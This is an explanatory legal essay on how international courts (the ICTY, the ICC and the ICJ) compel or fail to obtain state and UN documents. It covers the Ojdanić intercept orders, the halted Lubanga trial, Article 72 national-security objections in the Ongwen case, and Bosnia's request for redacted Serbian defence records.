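The prosecutors tried again, this time requesting an order to Croatia alone, and the trial judges issued one on 30 January 1998. Croatia returned to the Appeals Chamber within a month. An ICTY appeal ruling records that another bench issued a binding order to Croatia on 4 February 1999, in the case of Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez, two other Bosnian Croats. Croatia challenged that order as well, and lost in September.

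The IRMCT's *Orders to States for producing documents or information* reproduces the main passages of the September ruling, which favoured the party asking for documents. A state had no right to a hearing before the judges issued an order and could not dispute the documents' relevance to the trial. A request could describe a category of documents if the description was clear enough for the state to find them. It could cover hundreds of documents if the needs of the trial justified the work.

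Two months later the tribunal's judges wrote a procedure for such orders into their rules. The ICTY's *Amendments and Additions to the Tribunal's Rules of Procedure and Evidence* (1999) announced that the procedure, Rule 54 *bis*, had come into force on 7 December. The prosecution or defence must apply in writing, identify the documents as far as possible, show that they are relevant and necessary for a fair decision, and explain what it has already done to get the state's help.

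The state can object to disclosure only on national security grounds. It may ask for a closed hearing and for permission to submit redacted documents. If the judges issued the order without hearing from the state, it can later ask them to set the order aside, on the same grounds only. In 2005, in a dispute over Serbian records, the appeal judges confirmed that the court decides whether an interest is one of national security.

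Under the rule, the state does the searching. In the Milošević trial, the ICTY's judges held that the rule did not allow them to give a party physical access to a state's collections of documents. A prosecutor who doubted a government's claim that a document did not exist could not use the rule to search for it.

### The American and NATO intercepts

The largest test of the rule came from the defence. On 17 November 2005, trial judges ordered Canada, Iceland, Luxembourg, the United States and NATO to produce the intercepts that Ojdanić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff during the Kosovo war, had asked for. The order covered his conversations with any of 23 named people between 1 January and 20 June 1999, as well as conversations in which Yugoslav or Serbian officials mentioned him. Each conversation had to relate to one of four issues, such as whether he knew of the deportation of Kosovo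 Albanians or tried to prevent crimes. SENSE reported that the governments and NATO had 21 days to ask for protective measures.

On 12 May 2006, the ICTY's appeal judges rejected several arguments in the American challenge. Ojdanić only had to make a reasonable effort to show that the intercepts existed, and he had done so by submitting press reports and an expert's statement. He did not have to prove their existence, which an outsider can rarely do. The United States said that it had searched all its holdings and found nothing exculpatory on the four issues. The judges answered that a state may not limit a request to what it thinks would help the accused, because the defence is better placed to judge that and may find a use even for a document that looks incriminating.

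The judges nevertheless set aside the order to the United States, because Ojdanić had refused the Rule 70 offer and because possessing intelligence is different from having originated it. The trial judges had written that only possession mattered, so a state or organisation had to produce a recording no matter who had made it. The United States objected that governments share intelligence on the understanding that the state which first obtained it still controls its release. Diplomats and lawyers call this the originator principle.

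The appeal judges agreed with the United States that if it released an ally's information without permission, other states might doubt its ability to keep secrets and share less with it. Closed hearings and redactions would not prevent this damage. A properly drafted order would therefore leave out information that the United States held but did not own. If Norland had recorded the general's telephone call and given a copy to an ally, the judges could order Norland to produce the recording but should not demand the copy from the ally.

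NATO won its own challenge on 15 May. It had argued, according to IWPR's *Appeals Chamber Rules on Ojdanic Documents* (2006), that it could not gather intelligence itself and that its members controlled any it held. The judges also extended the tribunal's power by holding, in passages quoted in the IRMCT's *Applicability to NATO as an international organisation*, that they could issue binding orders to international organisations, because states should not escape their duty to cooperate by acting together. NATO had also denied having any of the material. Cogan (2007), in *Cooperation with international tribunals*, points out that the judges could have decided the case on that fact alone, and suggests that they may have wanted to establish their authority over international organisations.

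The concern about allies is reasonable, but the ruling fits poorly with the one from 1997. The earlier judges wanted to examine security claims document by document, while the later ones accepted a claim covering a whole class of information without seeing any of it. They were reassured that Ojdanić could seek the same material from the states that had originated it, several of which had received orders of their own. But an accused person may not know who made a recording, and a state that made it can avoid an order by offering it under Rule 70.

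Cogan suspected that Ojdanić's request was "graymail", in which a defendant demands secrets hoping that the government will drop the case rather than reveal them. One of Ojdanić's lawyers, Peter Robinson, had published a novel in which counsel for a Serbian warlord, also called Dragoljub, explains the strategy to his client. Cogan concedes that motives are hard to prove. The tactic is also less promising at an international tribunal than in a national court, because the government with the secrets is not the one prosecuting. And Ojdanić had a legitimate use for the recordings. Without them he would have to rely on memories that were six or seven years old, from witnesses whose credibility the prosecutors were likely to attack.

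### What states handed over

Croatia's behaviour is the best evidence of what the tribunal's power to order documents could achieve, and that evidence is mixed. In 1997 Croatia produced some documents under pressure from McDonald's subpoena, while denying her right to issue it. It then fought the orders of 1998 and 1999. Its defeat over the second order established its obligations to the tribunal, but a state that has lost an appeal may still hand over little. According to Cogan, Croatia had by December 2005 supplied an intercept that Ojdanić's lawyers mentioned in their arguments.

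Army records can help to determine whether a commander was responsible for crimes, and Blaškić's own sentence depended largely on that question. In 2000 the trial judges sentenced him to 45 years in prison. In 2004 the Appeals Chamber found that he did not bear command responsibility for most of the charges and reduced the sentence to nine years.

The orders could also produce results from states that had not disputed the tribunal's powers. Before the 2005 ruling, Ojdanić conceded that Britain had complied with his main requests, and he said that Canada produced three documents after the ruling. Other defendants saw that they could use the rule against governments that did not want to help them. ICTY records show that in 2009 Radovan Karadžić was asking for binding orders against Germany and several other states.

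Getting information from the United States was much harder. The procedure suggested in 1997 assumed that a government would trust a single judge with its secrets. Cogan notes that ICTY judges had no security clearances, so the United States could not have given them the intercepts even with every protection in the rule. In August 2006 Ojdanić went back to the United States, NATO and Wesley Clark with a request under Rule 70.

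Anne-Laure Chaumette, in an article on binding orders and subpoenas, argues that the tribunal could never effectively compel the production of evidence. She is right about a determined state, since the judges could neither search its archives nor punish it. But the threat of an order gave governments a reason to negotiate, because a government that offered nothing risked a public finding that it had broken its obligations. The prosecutors had expected to use the power this way, and told the appeal judges in 1997 that they would try cooperation first and would rarely, if ever, need to compel a state that had stayed out of the war.

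## Confidential UN documents and the halted Lubanga trial

Judges halted the ICC's first trial on 13 June 2008, ten days before it was due to open. The accused, Thomas Lubanga, had led a militia in Ituri, a district in north-eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Prosecutors charged him with enlisting children under 15 and using them to fight. The prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, held more than 200 documents that might have helped the defence, but he had promised their providers, chiefly the UN, to keep them confidential.

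### Two duties in one treaty

Article 54(3)(e) of the Rome Statute grew out of the ICTY's Rule 70. It lets the prosecutor promise not to disclose, at any stage of a case, documents or information he obtained in confidence and "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence", unless the provider consents. As under Rule 70, he can use the material in evidence only with the provider's consent and after disclosing it to the accused.

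A promise of confidentiality can conflict with the Prosecutor's duty under Article 67(2) to disclose, as soon as practicable, any evidence in his "possession or control" that he believes to be exculpatory. If there is doubt about whether this duty applies, the court decides. Rule 77 also lets the defence inspect other items that are material to its preparation, subject to some restrictions.

The treaty does not say which article prevails. To resolve this conflict, lawyers for three victims who took part in the case argued that Article 67(2) covers only "evidence", and that confidential material cannot become evidence until its provider consents. The appeal judges rejected this argument in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor against the decision* (2008), because it would have let the prosecutor withhold large amounts of information without any judge reviewing it.

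### How the documents came in

The UN is not a party to the Rome Statute and works with the court under a separate 2004 agreement. Under Article 18(3) of that agreement, the UN and the prosecutor "may agree" that the UN will supply documents solely as leads. The prosecutor then needs the UN's consent to pass them to third parties or to "other organs of the Court", which include the judges. Without that consent, neither the judges nor Lubanga could see a document supplied on these terms.

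A memorandum of 8 November 2005 made this option the default for documents held by MONUC, the UN peacekeeping mission in Congo. Everything the prosecutor received from the mission's files came under Article 18(3) unless a senior peacekeeping official specified otherwise in writing. Moreno-Ocampo told the appeal judges that the court's registrar had signed the memorandum. The judges pointed out that he had signed it too, and said he should have mentioned it.

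Lubanga's lawyers said the case involved about 8,000 confidential documents. They also said that such material made up roughly 55% of what prosecutors had gathered in the whole Congo investigation, and that the prosecutor did not dispute this. The memorandum cannot account for all of this material. Georghios Pikis, one of the appeal judges, noted in a separate opinion that many of the documents had arrived before June 2004, when neither agreement existed. But the UN's general practice was similar. African Arguments' *Thoughts on ICC-UN Cooperation* says the case publicly confirmed that the UN routinely sought the protection of Article 54(3)(e) for everything it gave the prosecutor under its cooperation agreements.

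In May 2008 the presiding judge, Adrian Fulford, asked whether the agreements were limited to leads. The prosecution replied, "Not at all," and said it had wanted to get the documents as quickly as possible, pick out those it might use as evidence and then ask for permission. It cited a letter, also dated 8 November 2005, recording an understanding that the UN would generally try to agree to such requests. The ICC's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), which halted the trial, records the exchange.

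The same practice was causing trouble in the court's second Congolese case, against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui. Prosecutors had collected 1,632 confidential documents that they considered relevant, although the case concerned a one-day attack on one village.

### What the judges could not see

In October 2007 the prosecution assured the trial judges that the UN was "very well prepared to lift the restrictions". By March 2008, providers had refused to release 181 documents and had not yet given an answer on another 35.

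On 3 April 2008 the judges ordered the prosecution to show them the documents. It answered that its agreements forbade this, and that it could not even supply descriptions. In May the judges promised not to pass anything on without the providers' consent, but the UN still refused. By 10 June the position was as follows:

- The prosecution had 207 items that it could not disclose. It considered about 95 of them potentially exculpatory and the other 112 material to the preparation of the defence.
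- The UN had supplied 156 of the items and had just released two of these to the defence. For 33 more, it was willing to explore giving the judges "elements of information", but not the documents themselves. There was no progress on the remaining 121.
- The judges had seen 32 items, all redacted, from six providers whose names they did not know.

According to the prosecution's summary, some of the documents suggested that Lubanga had acted under duress or in self-defence, that he had tried to demobilise child soldiers, or that he had too little command over the people who committed the crimes. Others suggested that Uganda, Rwanda and other countries controlled his militia. The prosecution said that such evidence could in principle affect the verdict but that these documents would not. It also said that it had given the defence similar material from other sources, so the judges could assess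 the undisclosed documents by analogy. The judges had no way to check whether the documents would affect the verdict or whether the material given to the defence was similar.

### The stay and the appeal

The trial judges stayed (suspended) the proceedings. They held that a fair trial requires disclosing exculpatory evidence to the accused, and that the prosecutor had withheld a significant amount of it by misusing Article 54(3)(e). Because the judges could not read the documents, they could not tell whether the trial would be fair without them.

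The trial judges called the Prosecutor's approach "a wholesale and serious abuse" of Article 54(3)(e) of the Rome Statute. They did not need to find that he had acted in bad faith, and they accepted that the UN had acted in good faith. They rejected his argument about similar evidence because an accused is entitled to both items. They wrote that they imposed the stay "with great reluctance", since it would deny the victims a hearing and affect their right to reparations.

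Moreno-Ocampo appealed, arguing that he had used the provision correctly and that the stay was excessive and premature. A week before the appeal ruling, he tried to withdraw the first argument, saying the providers had now agreed to let the judges see everything. The appeal judges considered it anyway and unanimously upheld the stay on 21 October 2008.

The appeals judges read the trial judges' ruling narrowly, saying it had not limited how many documents a prosecutor may accept in confidence and had allowed that a lead might later become evidence if the provider agreed. They were most concerned that the prosecutor had accepted large amounts of material before he could judge its relevance to future cases, and had promised to keep it even from the judges. They drew on *Rowe and Davis v. United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights had held that a trial is unfair if prosecutors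 alone weigh the defence's need for hidden evidence against the public interest in secrecy.

In paragraph 48 of the judgment they set out what should happen when a prosecutor holds confidential material that may be exculpatory:

1. The judges examine the material in a one-sided hearing with the prosecutor. They must respect his promise to the provider, so they cannot order him to disclose it to the defence.
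2. They decide whether he would have had to disclose it if he had not received it in confidence.
3. If so, he asks the provider for consent and tells it about the ruling.
4. If the provider refuses, the judges decide whether other measures can protect the accused and keep the trial fair.

The judgment mentions several such measures, which the prosecutor had proposed. He could look for similar exculpatory evidence elsewhere, provide a summary, accept the relevant facts as true, or amend or withdraw charges. The appeal judges thought these might work, particularly for small numbers of documents.

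Suppose prosecutors hold Norland's recording of the general telling his officers to let the villagers leave unharmed, and Norland refuses to allow its release. The prosecutors might formally accept that the general gave this order, so that his lawyers would not have to prove it. If the judges thought this inadequate, they could stop the trial. Norland would keep control of the recording but could not make the judges try the general without it.

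Lubanga's lawyers argued that only the defence can properly tell what will help the accused, and the defence is absent from the hearing. The method the ICTY's appeal judges suggested in 1997 for inspecting secret files had the same weakness.

A state could also abuse the procedure. If it wanted the general to go free, it could give prosecutors an exculpatory document in confidence, refuse to let them disclose it and hope that the trial would collapse. Prosecutors could reduce this risk by finding the same facts elsewhere, but they would have to start well before the trial.

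### Why the stay was temporary

In 2006 the appeal judges held that a court must stop a case if violations of the accused's rights make a fair trial impossible. Lubanga was then alleging illegal detention and ill-treatment, which no later step could have undone. The unfairness in 2008 could still be remedied, because the providers could change their minds. The appeal judges therefore treated the stay as conditional. The trial judges could lift it if the obstacle disappeared and the delay had not itself become unfair, but they had to review it from time to time and might eventually have to make it permanent.

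Judge Pikis agreed with the stay but thought it should end the case. "Impossibility admits of no qualification," he wrote. Lubanga had been in custody for more than two years, and Pikis thought that allowing the case to be revived at some unspecified date ignored Lubanga's right to a timely trial. His objection was serious, but a permanent stay would have ended the case because of the providers' refusal, even if they relented a few weeks later.

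By then the trial judges had turned down one attempt to restart the trial. In July 2008 the prosecution applied to lift the stay, listing 204 documents, 152 from the UN and the rest from six non-governmental organisations. By late August the UN had agreed to give the defence 53 of its documents in full and 83 with redactions, while 16 remained under review. The UN would also let the trial judges read the withheld material and take notes. But until the appeal judges had accepted the same confidentiality terms, the trial judges would have to return the documents and remove any quotations or paraphrases from their notes.

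On 3 September, the trial judges refused to lift the stay, in the ICC's *Decision on the Prosecution's Application to Lift the Stay of Proceedings* (2008). They needed to keep the documents throughout the trial, because a page that looked unimportant at the start might matter once witnesses had testified. They had already warned that they were unlikely to accept a system that required them to memorise large amounts of information. They also wanted the appeal judges to have unrestricted access to the same documents and to any ruling about them. The prosecution could also offer the prospect of disclosing only three of the documents from non-governmental organisations.

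The providers relented within weeks. Human Rights Watch reports that on 13 October the prosecution told the trial judges it could give them and the appeal judges full access to all of the more than 200 documents. In mid-November the trial judges lifted the stay because the reasons for it had "fallen away", according to the ICC's *Stay of proceedings in the Lubanga case is lifted*. Lubanga would not necessarily see every page. A core issue was whether the judges could allow material to be withheld to protect witnesses, victims and others at risk, according to an abstract of the written ruling, *Reasons for oral decision lifting the stay of proceedings* (2012).

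Lubanga remained in custody throughout. The trial judges ordered his release in July, but the prosecution appealed, and the appeal judges overturned the order on the day they upheld the stay.

The trial opened on 26 January 2009. The judges halted it again in July 2010 because the prosecutor had disobeyed an order to disclose to the defence the identity of a person who had assisted his investigation. The appeal judges reversed that stay three months later, as AMICC's *Lubanga trial to resume after Appeals Chamber reverses stay* (2010) reports. Lubanga then asked the trial judges to end the case permanently, alleging that some prosecution witnesses were corrupt. They refused, according to *Why Lubanga's Trial Resumes* (2011). They convicted him in March 2012 and sentenced him in July to 14 years in prison.

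### Could the prosecutor have known?

Moreno-Ocampo's best argument was that nobody can tell on receiving a document whether it will prove exculpatory. He had collected much of the material before choosing whom to charge. At that stage, a report that Ugandan officers were giving orders to a militia is useful background, and it becomes exculpatory only when the militia's leader is on trial and says he was not in control. The prosecution also said it could not have opened the Congo investigation without the UN's confidential documents.

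The appeal judges accepted that a prosecutor may be unable to predict with certainty how he will use such material. But if the prosecutor could not rule out that the documents would help a future defendant, he needed the UN's agreement that judges could at least read them. Under Article 18(3), the two sides "may agree" to exclude the judges but did not have to, so he was free to ask for other terms. The record also showed that he knew when he accepted the documents that they might contain exculpatory information, and that he was relying on the providers to release it later if necessary.

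The prosecutor said that he had generally promised confidentiality only when a provider would otherwise have given him nothing. He made an exception for documents supplied under the MONUC memorandum, which were automatically confidential. He had not first established that the UN would insist on secrecy for each of them. The defence said that one document covered by an agreement was already public.

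The UN's actions after the stay also suggest that it had kept more secret than it needed to. It had released two documents to the defence in early June, and by late August it was willing to release 136 in full or in part. Some may have become less dangerous to release since 2004, and the UN may have accepted risks it would otherwise have refused because the trial was at stake. Even so, many of the documents evidently did not need complete secrecy by the summer of 2008.

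The argument from uncertainty also grew weaker with time. Lubanga was in the court's custody from March 2006, and by October of that year prosecutors had identified 33 confidential documents that they would have had to disclose if the providers had not refused. From then on they knew whom the material might help. Pikis thought they should have used it for the purpose set out in Article 54(3)(e), to find witnesses or records that established the same facts and could be disclosed. He saw no sign of a consistent effort to do so.

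Pikis disagreed with the trial judges on this point. They had distinguished between leads and material that is itself evidence, while he held that the article restricts the purpose for which a prosecutor accepts a document, whatever the document contains. His reading is more practical, since decisive evidence such as Norland's recording can also be a lead. The trial judges expected conflicts with the duty of disclosure to be "negligible" if prosecutors used the article properly. That was probably too optimistic, since a genuine lead can point towards innocence.

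### Later agreements with the UN

The UN and the court later made confidential disclosure the exception. Their 2013 memorandum for the peacekeeping mission in Côte d'Ivoire requires the prosecutor to specify the documents or categories of documents sought, explain their relevance and say why the information is not reasonably available elsewhere. The UN undertakes to supply documents without conditions where possible. If a document contains sensitive information, the UN can redact it or ask the court for protective measures. It may use the confidentiality terms of Article 18(3) only exceptionally, when it sees no other way to meet the request. The UN used this memorandum as the template for its 2014 agreement on Mali, which became the model for one on the Central African Republic.

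The *Best Practices Manual for United Nations – International Criminal Court Cooperation* (United Nations, 2016), written for UN staff, rules out requests for broad categories of documents. But because prosecutors may have no way of knowing what the UN holds, a UN office may let them look through some of its files on site. A UN representative stays in the room, and the prosecutors may not copy anything. They may note only what they need to identify a document and request it later. The UN leaves out anything it received in confidence.

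Prosecutors can therefore learn something about a document before they accept it, which Moreno-Ocampo said was impossible. He might have found the procedure too slow early in an investigation, since the prosecution told the judges in 2007 that it could ask the UN specific questions only later. Neither the memorandum nor the manual shows how often prosecutors still accept material under Article 54(3)(e), or on what terms they did so in 2025 and 2026.

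The new arrangements make another halted trial less likely, but they do not guarantee that the accused will get the documents he needs. If the UN withholds a document from the prosecutor, the prosecutor never possesses it and so has no duty to disclose it under Article 67(2). Defence lawyers can ask the UN for documents themselves, usually through the court's registrar, but they too must describe what they want. The manual's passage on searching files in person mentions the prosecutor and other offices of the court, but not the defence.

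## When a state refuses the International Criminal Court: Article 72

An ICC member state that objects to disclosure on national security grounds must negotiate with the court, but the judges cannot force it to hand over a document. Article 72 of the Rome Statute, reprinted in CJAD's *Rome Statute Art. 72*, governs the negotiation and what the judges may do if it fails. In 1997, the ICTY's judges claimed the final say over such objections. The Rome Statute, adopted the following summer, gave the final say to the state, at least for documents the state still holds.

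### From objection to refusal

Article 72 applies whenever a state believes, at any stage of a case, that disclosing its information would harm its national security interests. Under a 2010 Ugandan law quoted in CJAD's *Refusal of ICC request*, a minister forms that opinion when the court requests documents. The treaty does not define national security, and *National Security Evidence* (Zemach, 2014) cites two views of what the term covers. Otto Triffterer, who edited a commentary on the treaty, thought the term included a state's sovereignty and structure as well as military matters. Rodney Dixon, Helen Duffy and Christopher Hall wanted the court to interpret it strictly.

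A state may object to a request it receives, intervene if it learns that someone else is about to disclose its information, or support a witness who refuses on security grounds to answer a question.

The state must then work with the prosecutor, the defence or the judges to try to resolve the dispute. Suppose Norland has joined the court, and the general's lawyers believe Norland recorded him telling his officers to let the villagers leave. They ask, through the court, for every call Norland intercepted that month. When Norland objects, the lawyers could narrow the request to one call. The judges could decide that the call is irrelevant, or that an officer who heard it can testify instead. Norland could offer a summary or a redacted transcript, or insist on a closed hearing or one with only one side present.

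Mark Klamberg notes in Case Matrix Network's *Article 62*, part of an online commentary on the treaty, that the drafters modelled these steps on the Blaškić ruling. The judges in that case expected to read almost every disputed document themselves, but Article 72 lets a state refuse to show a document even to one judge if it considers that no conditions would make this safe.

A state that refuses must give the prosecutor or the court its specific reasons, unless describing them would harm its security. Norland could hardly explain why the recording is sensitive without revealing that it could listen to the general's telephone. Hans-Jörg Behrens, whom Zemach quotes, predicted that this exception "will be the rule rather than the exception".

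### What the judges can do about a refusal

The judges next decide whether the evidence is relevant and necessary for establishing guilt or innocence. If it is, their powers under Article 72(7) depend mainly on who has the evidence.

If the court asked Norland itself for the recording, Norland can rely on Article 93(4), which lets a member withhold evidence that "relates to its national security" (CJAD, *Rome Statute Art. 93(4)*). The judges cannot then order Norland to produce it. They can consult Norland again, in private if necessary. If they conclude that Norland is breaking its treaty obligations by invoking the article, they can refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, or to the Security Council if the Council sent the case to the court. They can also draw an inference about the fact in dispute. The same limits apply when a witness refuses to answer and the witness's state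 invokes Article 93(4).

The judges may order disclosure "in all other circumstances". According to Klamberg, this would include cases where the court, the defence or a third party already has the information. If Norland had given prosecutors the recording without conditions and later opposed its disclosure, the judges could order the prosecutors to show it to the general. They could not do so if the prosecutors had accepted it as a confidential lead, because Article 72 leaves those agreements intact. A cautious government therefore has good reason to insist on such an agreement before handing anything over.

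Referral puts little pressure on a state. Behrens thought a decision by the Assembly "would have moral rather than practical consequences". Referral can also be slow, as the ICC's prosecution of Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, showed in a dispute that was not about national security. In November 2013 prosecutors asked the judges to find that Kenya had failed to produce Kenyatta's financial and other records. Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice reports that the judges refused a year later, holding that they had discretion over such findings and referrals. The ICC's appeal judges reversed the decision. By mid-2016 the court was no longer prosecuting Kenyatta.

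### Documents that came from another state

If Norland had given an ally a copy of the recording in confidence, and the court asked the ally for it, Article 73 would require the ally to seek Norland's consent. As a member of the court, Norland would have to agree or settle the matter with the judges under Article 72. William Schabas, a scholar of the court, considers this part of Article 73 redundant, because the judges could have asked Norland directly.

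If Norland were not a member of the court, it could refuse without giving a security reason. The ally would then tell the court that it could not provide the recording, and Article 73 gives the judges no further step. An international organisation that had supplied a document in confidence could block its release in the same way.

Article 73 matters most for American intelligence. A member state that holds such intelligence in confidence must ask the United States for consent to disclose it, and if the United States refuses, the member may lawfully withhold it from the court. The ICTY could still order the originating state to produce its intelligence, but the ICC normally has no such power over a state outside the treaty. Duffy and Hall argue that judges should read "in confidence" narrowly, so that a member cannot use Article 73 to hide evidence of crimes by its own nationals.

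### Why the drafters gave states the last word

A British draft from the spring of 1998 would have let the court overrule a state only if the state was clearly acting in bad faith and its claim was "manifestly without foundation". Human Rights Watch's *The Protection of National Security*, written for the negotiators, supported most of the draft but objected to the bad-faith test because a state might make an unfounded claim by mistake, and judges would rarely have enough information to prove dishonesty. Human Rights Watch wanted the court to hear the state in private and then decide for itself.

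The United States and France had proposed making national security an absolute bar. David Scheffer, who led the American delegation in Rome, wrote afterwards that "our view prevailed" and that governments had kept "the right of final refusal". Human Rights Watch had more success with the grounds for refusal. The final text leaves out "ordre public" (public order) and "other essential interests", which the group had criticised as too vague, but keeps the loose phrase "relates to".

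The negotiators had reasonable grounds for compromise. A judge who reads a transcript may not know what a foreign intelligence service could learn from it, and even Human Rights Watch thought it would be "irresponsible" for a court to ignore security. The negotiators also had to persuade governments to join, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, unlike the ICTY's statute. Beaucillon (2012) describes Article 72 as a prudent compromise that created a "State-centred mechanism" in place of a powerful court.

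The United States pressed hardest for the concession but never joined the court. Britain and France did join, and both might have hesitated if the court could have demanded their military secrets.

### The informant in the Ongwen trial

Uganda invoked Article 72 in 2018, during the trial of Dominic Ongwen, a former commander in the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA). He faced 70 counts for crimes between July 2002 and December 2005. Ongwen's lawyers planned to argue that he had acted under duress, because the LRA's leader, Joseph Kony, killed commanders who displeased him. Their best example was Kony's deputy, Vincent Otti, who died in 2007. According to International Justice Monitor's *Ongwen Lawyers Pursue Details of Vincent Otti's Death* (2018), Ongwen's lead lawyer called information about that death "key" to the defence.

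Prosecutors had asked Uganda about Otti in November 2007 and received an army report and a sound recording. *Judge rejects Ongwen lawyers bid to unmask Ugandan spy* (Kendi, 2018) reports that the government had used an informant to ask Kony about Otti's death. On 16 March 2018 Judge Bertram Schmitt, who handled procedural questions for the trial bench, ordered the prosecutors to give the defence the recording and the informant's name. The prosecutors had five days to argue for withholding the name.

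The prosecutors responded with a letter from the Ugandan government. Kwamchetsi Makokha, writing for Journalists For Justice, reports that the government warned of "revenge attacks and stigmatisation" against the informant and the informant's family. Schmitt found that nobody had substantiated a reason for secrecy. Uganda's attorney general, William Byaruhanga, then wrote to the court directly. In his letter, which ICC records date to 24 April, he invoked Article 72 and said that revealing the name would harm national security. Human Rights Watch had wanted to keep these concerns separate in 1998, arguing that the safety of a state's agents was not in itself a national security question.

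On 7 May the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, tried to end the dispute by offering to accept as fact that Kony had caused Otti to be killed. In her proposed statement, she added that the killing was consistent with Kony holding an implicit threat of lethal violence over his subordinates.

Schmitt reversed his order on 1 June, in a ruling reissued later that month as the ICC's *Corrected version of Decision in Response to an Article 72(4) Intervention* (2018). He held that the defence did not need the name, because the prosecution had conceded the point about Kony's threats and the informant had nothing else specific to add on duress. The defence already had a redacted transcript of the recording and a copy of the prosecutors' request to Uganda. He also relied on the attorney general's statement that disclosure would harm Uganda's security.

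On 26 June, Judge Schmitt refused the defence leave to appeal and said he did not know who the informant was. Ongwen's lawyers had wanted to argue that the judge could not assess the relevance of material he had not inspected, or accept Uganda's security claim without checking its accuracy. Schmitt answered that the issue would not affect the fairness or outcome of the trial. He also explained that he had originally ordered disclosure to make up for the prosecution's poor handling of its evidence, not because the defence needed the name.

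Schmitt's view of the evidence was defensible, because Otti died about two years after the last of the alleged crimes and the prosecution had conceded the main thing his death could prove. But he could not have known what else the informant might have told Ongwen's lawyers about life under Kony. In 2021 the judges convicted Ongwen and rejected his defence of duress despite the concession.

Schmitt may have had the power to order disclosure despite Uganda's objection. In his March order, he assumed that the prosecutors could supply the name themselves, which would put the case among the "other circumstances" in paragraph 7. He did not need to use that power once he had decided that the name was immaterial.

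Disputes of this kind seem to be very rare. Triffterer expected national security information to be relevant in most of the court's cases, but Klamberg's commentary cites no ICC ruling under Article 72 as of its last update in June 2016, when the treaty had been in force for 14 years. The Ongwen dispute may still be the only well-documented one in 2026, though confidential filings could conceal others. Disputes may be rare partly because governments outside the treaty hold much of the intelligence, and member states can set conditions on the leads they offer. Prosecutors who expect a refusal may also decide not to ask.

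### Whether the accused can still get a fair trial

When a state withholds evidence that the accused needs, the judges can draw an inference in his favour or stay the trial. Zemach argues that in practice neither power is enough to guarantee a fair trial. Schabas reasons that the absence of a necessary fact bearing on guilt should generally raise a doubt, and that the judges should then acquit.

Judges may be reluctant to go that far. Zemach cites Jacob Katz Cogan's warning that international courts could become biased against defendants because the courts' survival depends on convictions. Zemach also cites Sonja Starr's argument that the cost, length and political prominence of these trials make it very hard for judges to order a release or retrial.

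To draw an inference, the judges also need some idea of what the missing document contains. If the general's lawyers can describe the call, the judges can assume that he gave the order to spare the villagers. If the lawyers only suspect that Norland was listening, the judges can infer little. And a government that wanted him acquitted could get him a favourable inference by withholding a recording that would have convicted him.

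ICC judges halted the Lubanga trial, but the UN relented within months. A government protecting an intelligence source might never relent, and the judges would eventually have to end the case or proceed without the evidence.

Zemach proposes that the prosecutor, when selecting cases, consider whether the accused could have a fair trial, with access to material essential to the defence. This would apply whatever reason a state gave for withholding evidence. The treaty already allows the prosecutor to decline a prosecution that would not serve "the interests of justice". The main advantage of the proposal is that the question would come up before the accused had spent years in custody, as Lubanga had.

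The proposal could also give states more influence over who stands trial. A government could shield a suspect by withholding evidence that might help him. Ripley, drawing on an interview with David Crane, reports that the prospect of state cooperation already influences which cases prosecutors pursue, sometimes more than the gravity of the crimes does.

A postponed case may still be prosecuted later. Zemach notes that the treaty sets no time limit for prosecuting these crimes, and that the Balkan states cooperated with the ICTY after political change at home and pressure from abroad. Waiting may work when the evidence belongs to a government that could fall, but it is less promising when an established intelligence service holds the evidence, because its reasons for secrecy can survive a change of government. A prosecutor choosing a case may also not know that the evidence exists.

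## Redacted Serbian defence records at the International Court of Justice

Some of the evidence Bosnia and Herzegovina most wanted for its genocide case against Serbia was in the records of Belgrade's highest military council. Belgrade had given these records to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) for the trial of Slobodan Milošević, on condition that parts of them stayed sealed. Bosnia's lawyers had only redacted copies. They asked the ICJ to obtain the full text, but it decided the case in 2007 without doing so.

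### The council's minutes

The Supreme Defence Council directed the army of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, the state that Serbia and Montenegro formed in 1992. Its members were the presidents of the federation and of the two republics. Milošević was president of Serbia throughout the Bosnian war, so formally he was one of three members. Prosecutors wanted the council's minutes and stenographers' notes because they could show how much he really decided, and what the council knew about the Bosnian Serb army, which Belgrade was helping to pay and supply.

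ICTY prosecutors sought the records under Rule 54 *bis*, the tribunal's procedure for obtaining state documents. Belgrade handed over records in 2003 after negotiating protection for them. Carla Del Ponte, the chief prosecutor, had agreed to support reasonable protective measures. Geoffrey Nice, who led the case against Milošević in court, later publicly criticised her for agreeing.

The ICTY's judges, the prosecutors and Milošević could read the sealed passages, but the public and Bosnia could not. Bosnia had begun its case at the International Court of Justice on 20 March 1993 (*Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, 2007), and Belgrade had reportedly asked for secrecy with that case in mind.

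### Bosnia's request under Article 49

Article 49 of the ICJ's Statute allows the court to call on the parties to produce any document, even before the hearings begin. If a party refuses, the court takes "formal note" of the refusal. The article does not specify what follows from that note.

Bosnia asked the court to use this power in December 2005. Shortly before the hearings opened in February 2006, the court replied that it would not call for the documents at that stage but reserved the right to do so later on its own initiative. During the hearings, Serbia's representative confirmed that the government had classified the redacted sections as a military secret and a matter of national security. Bosnia's lawyers asked again, arguing that Serbia should not be allowed to answer their quotations from the redacted records unless it gave Bosnia and the court complete copies. If Serbia did not,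 they wanted the judges to draw their own conclusions.

The court never called for the documents. In its judgment of 26 February 2007, it observed that Bosnia had extensive evidence available, especially from the ICTY's accessible records. Bosnia had called a British general, Richard Dannatt, who used some of those records to explain the relationship between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs. On the request for an inference, the court wrote only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might be free to draw its own conclusions, and it did not say whether it had drawn any.

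Bosnia therefore had little to rely on, because the court had not asked Serbia for the records and so had no refusal of a court request to note formally under Article 49. If the judges had asked and Serbia had refused, they would at least have had to explain why the refusal did or did not count against Serbia.

### "Fully conclusive" evidence

The court held that a party accusing a state of something exceptionally grave must prove it with "fully conclusive" evidence. The judges had to be fully convinced that genocide was clearly established, and they applied the same standard to attribution, meaning whether the killers' acts counted as Serbia's own. For the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, they required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

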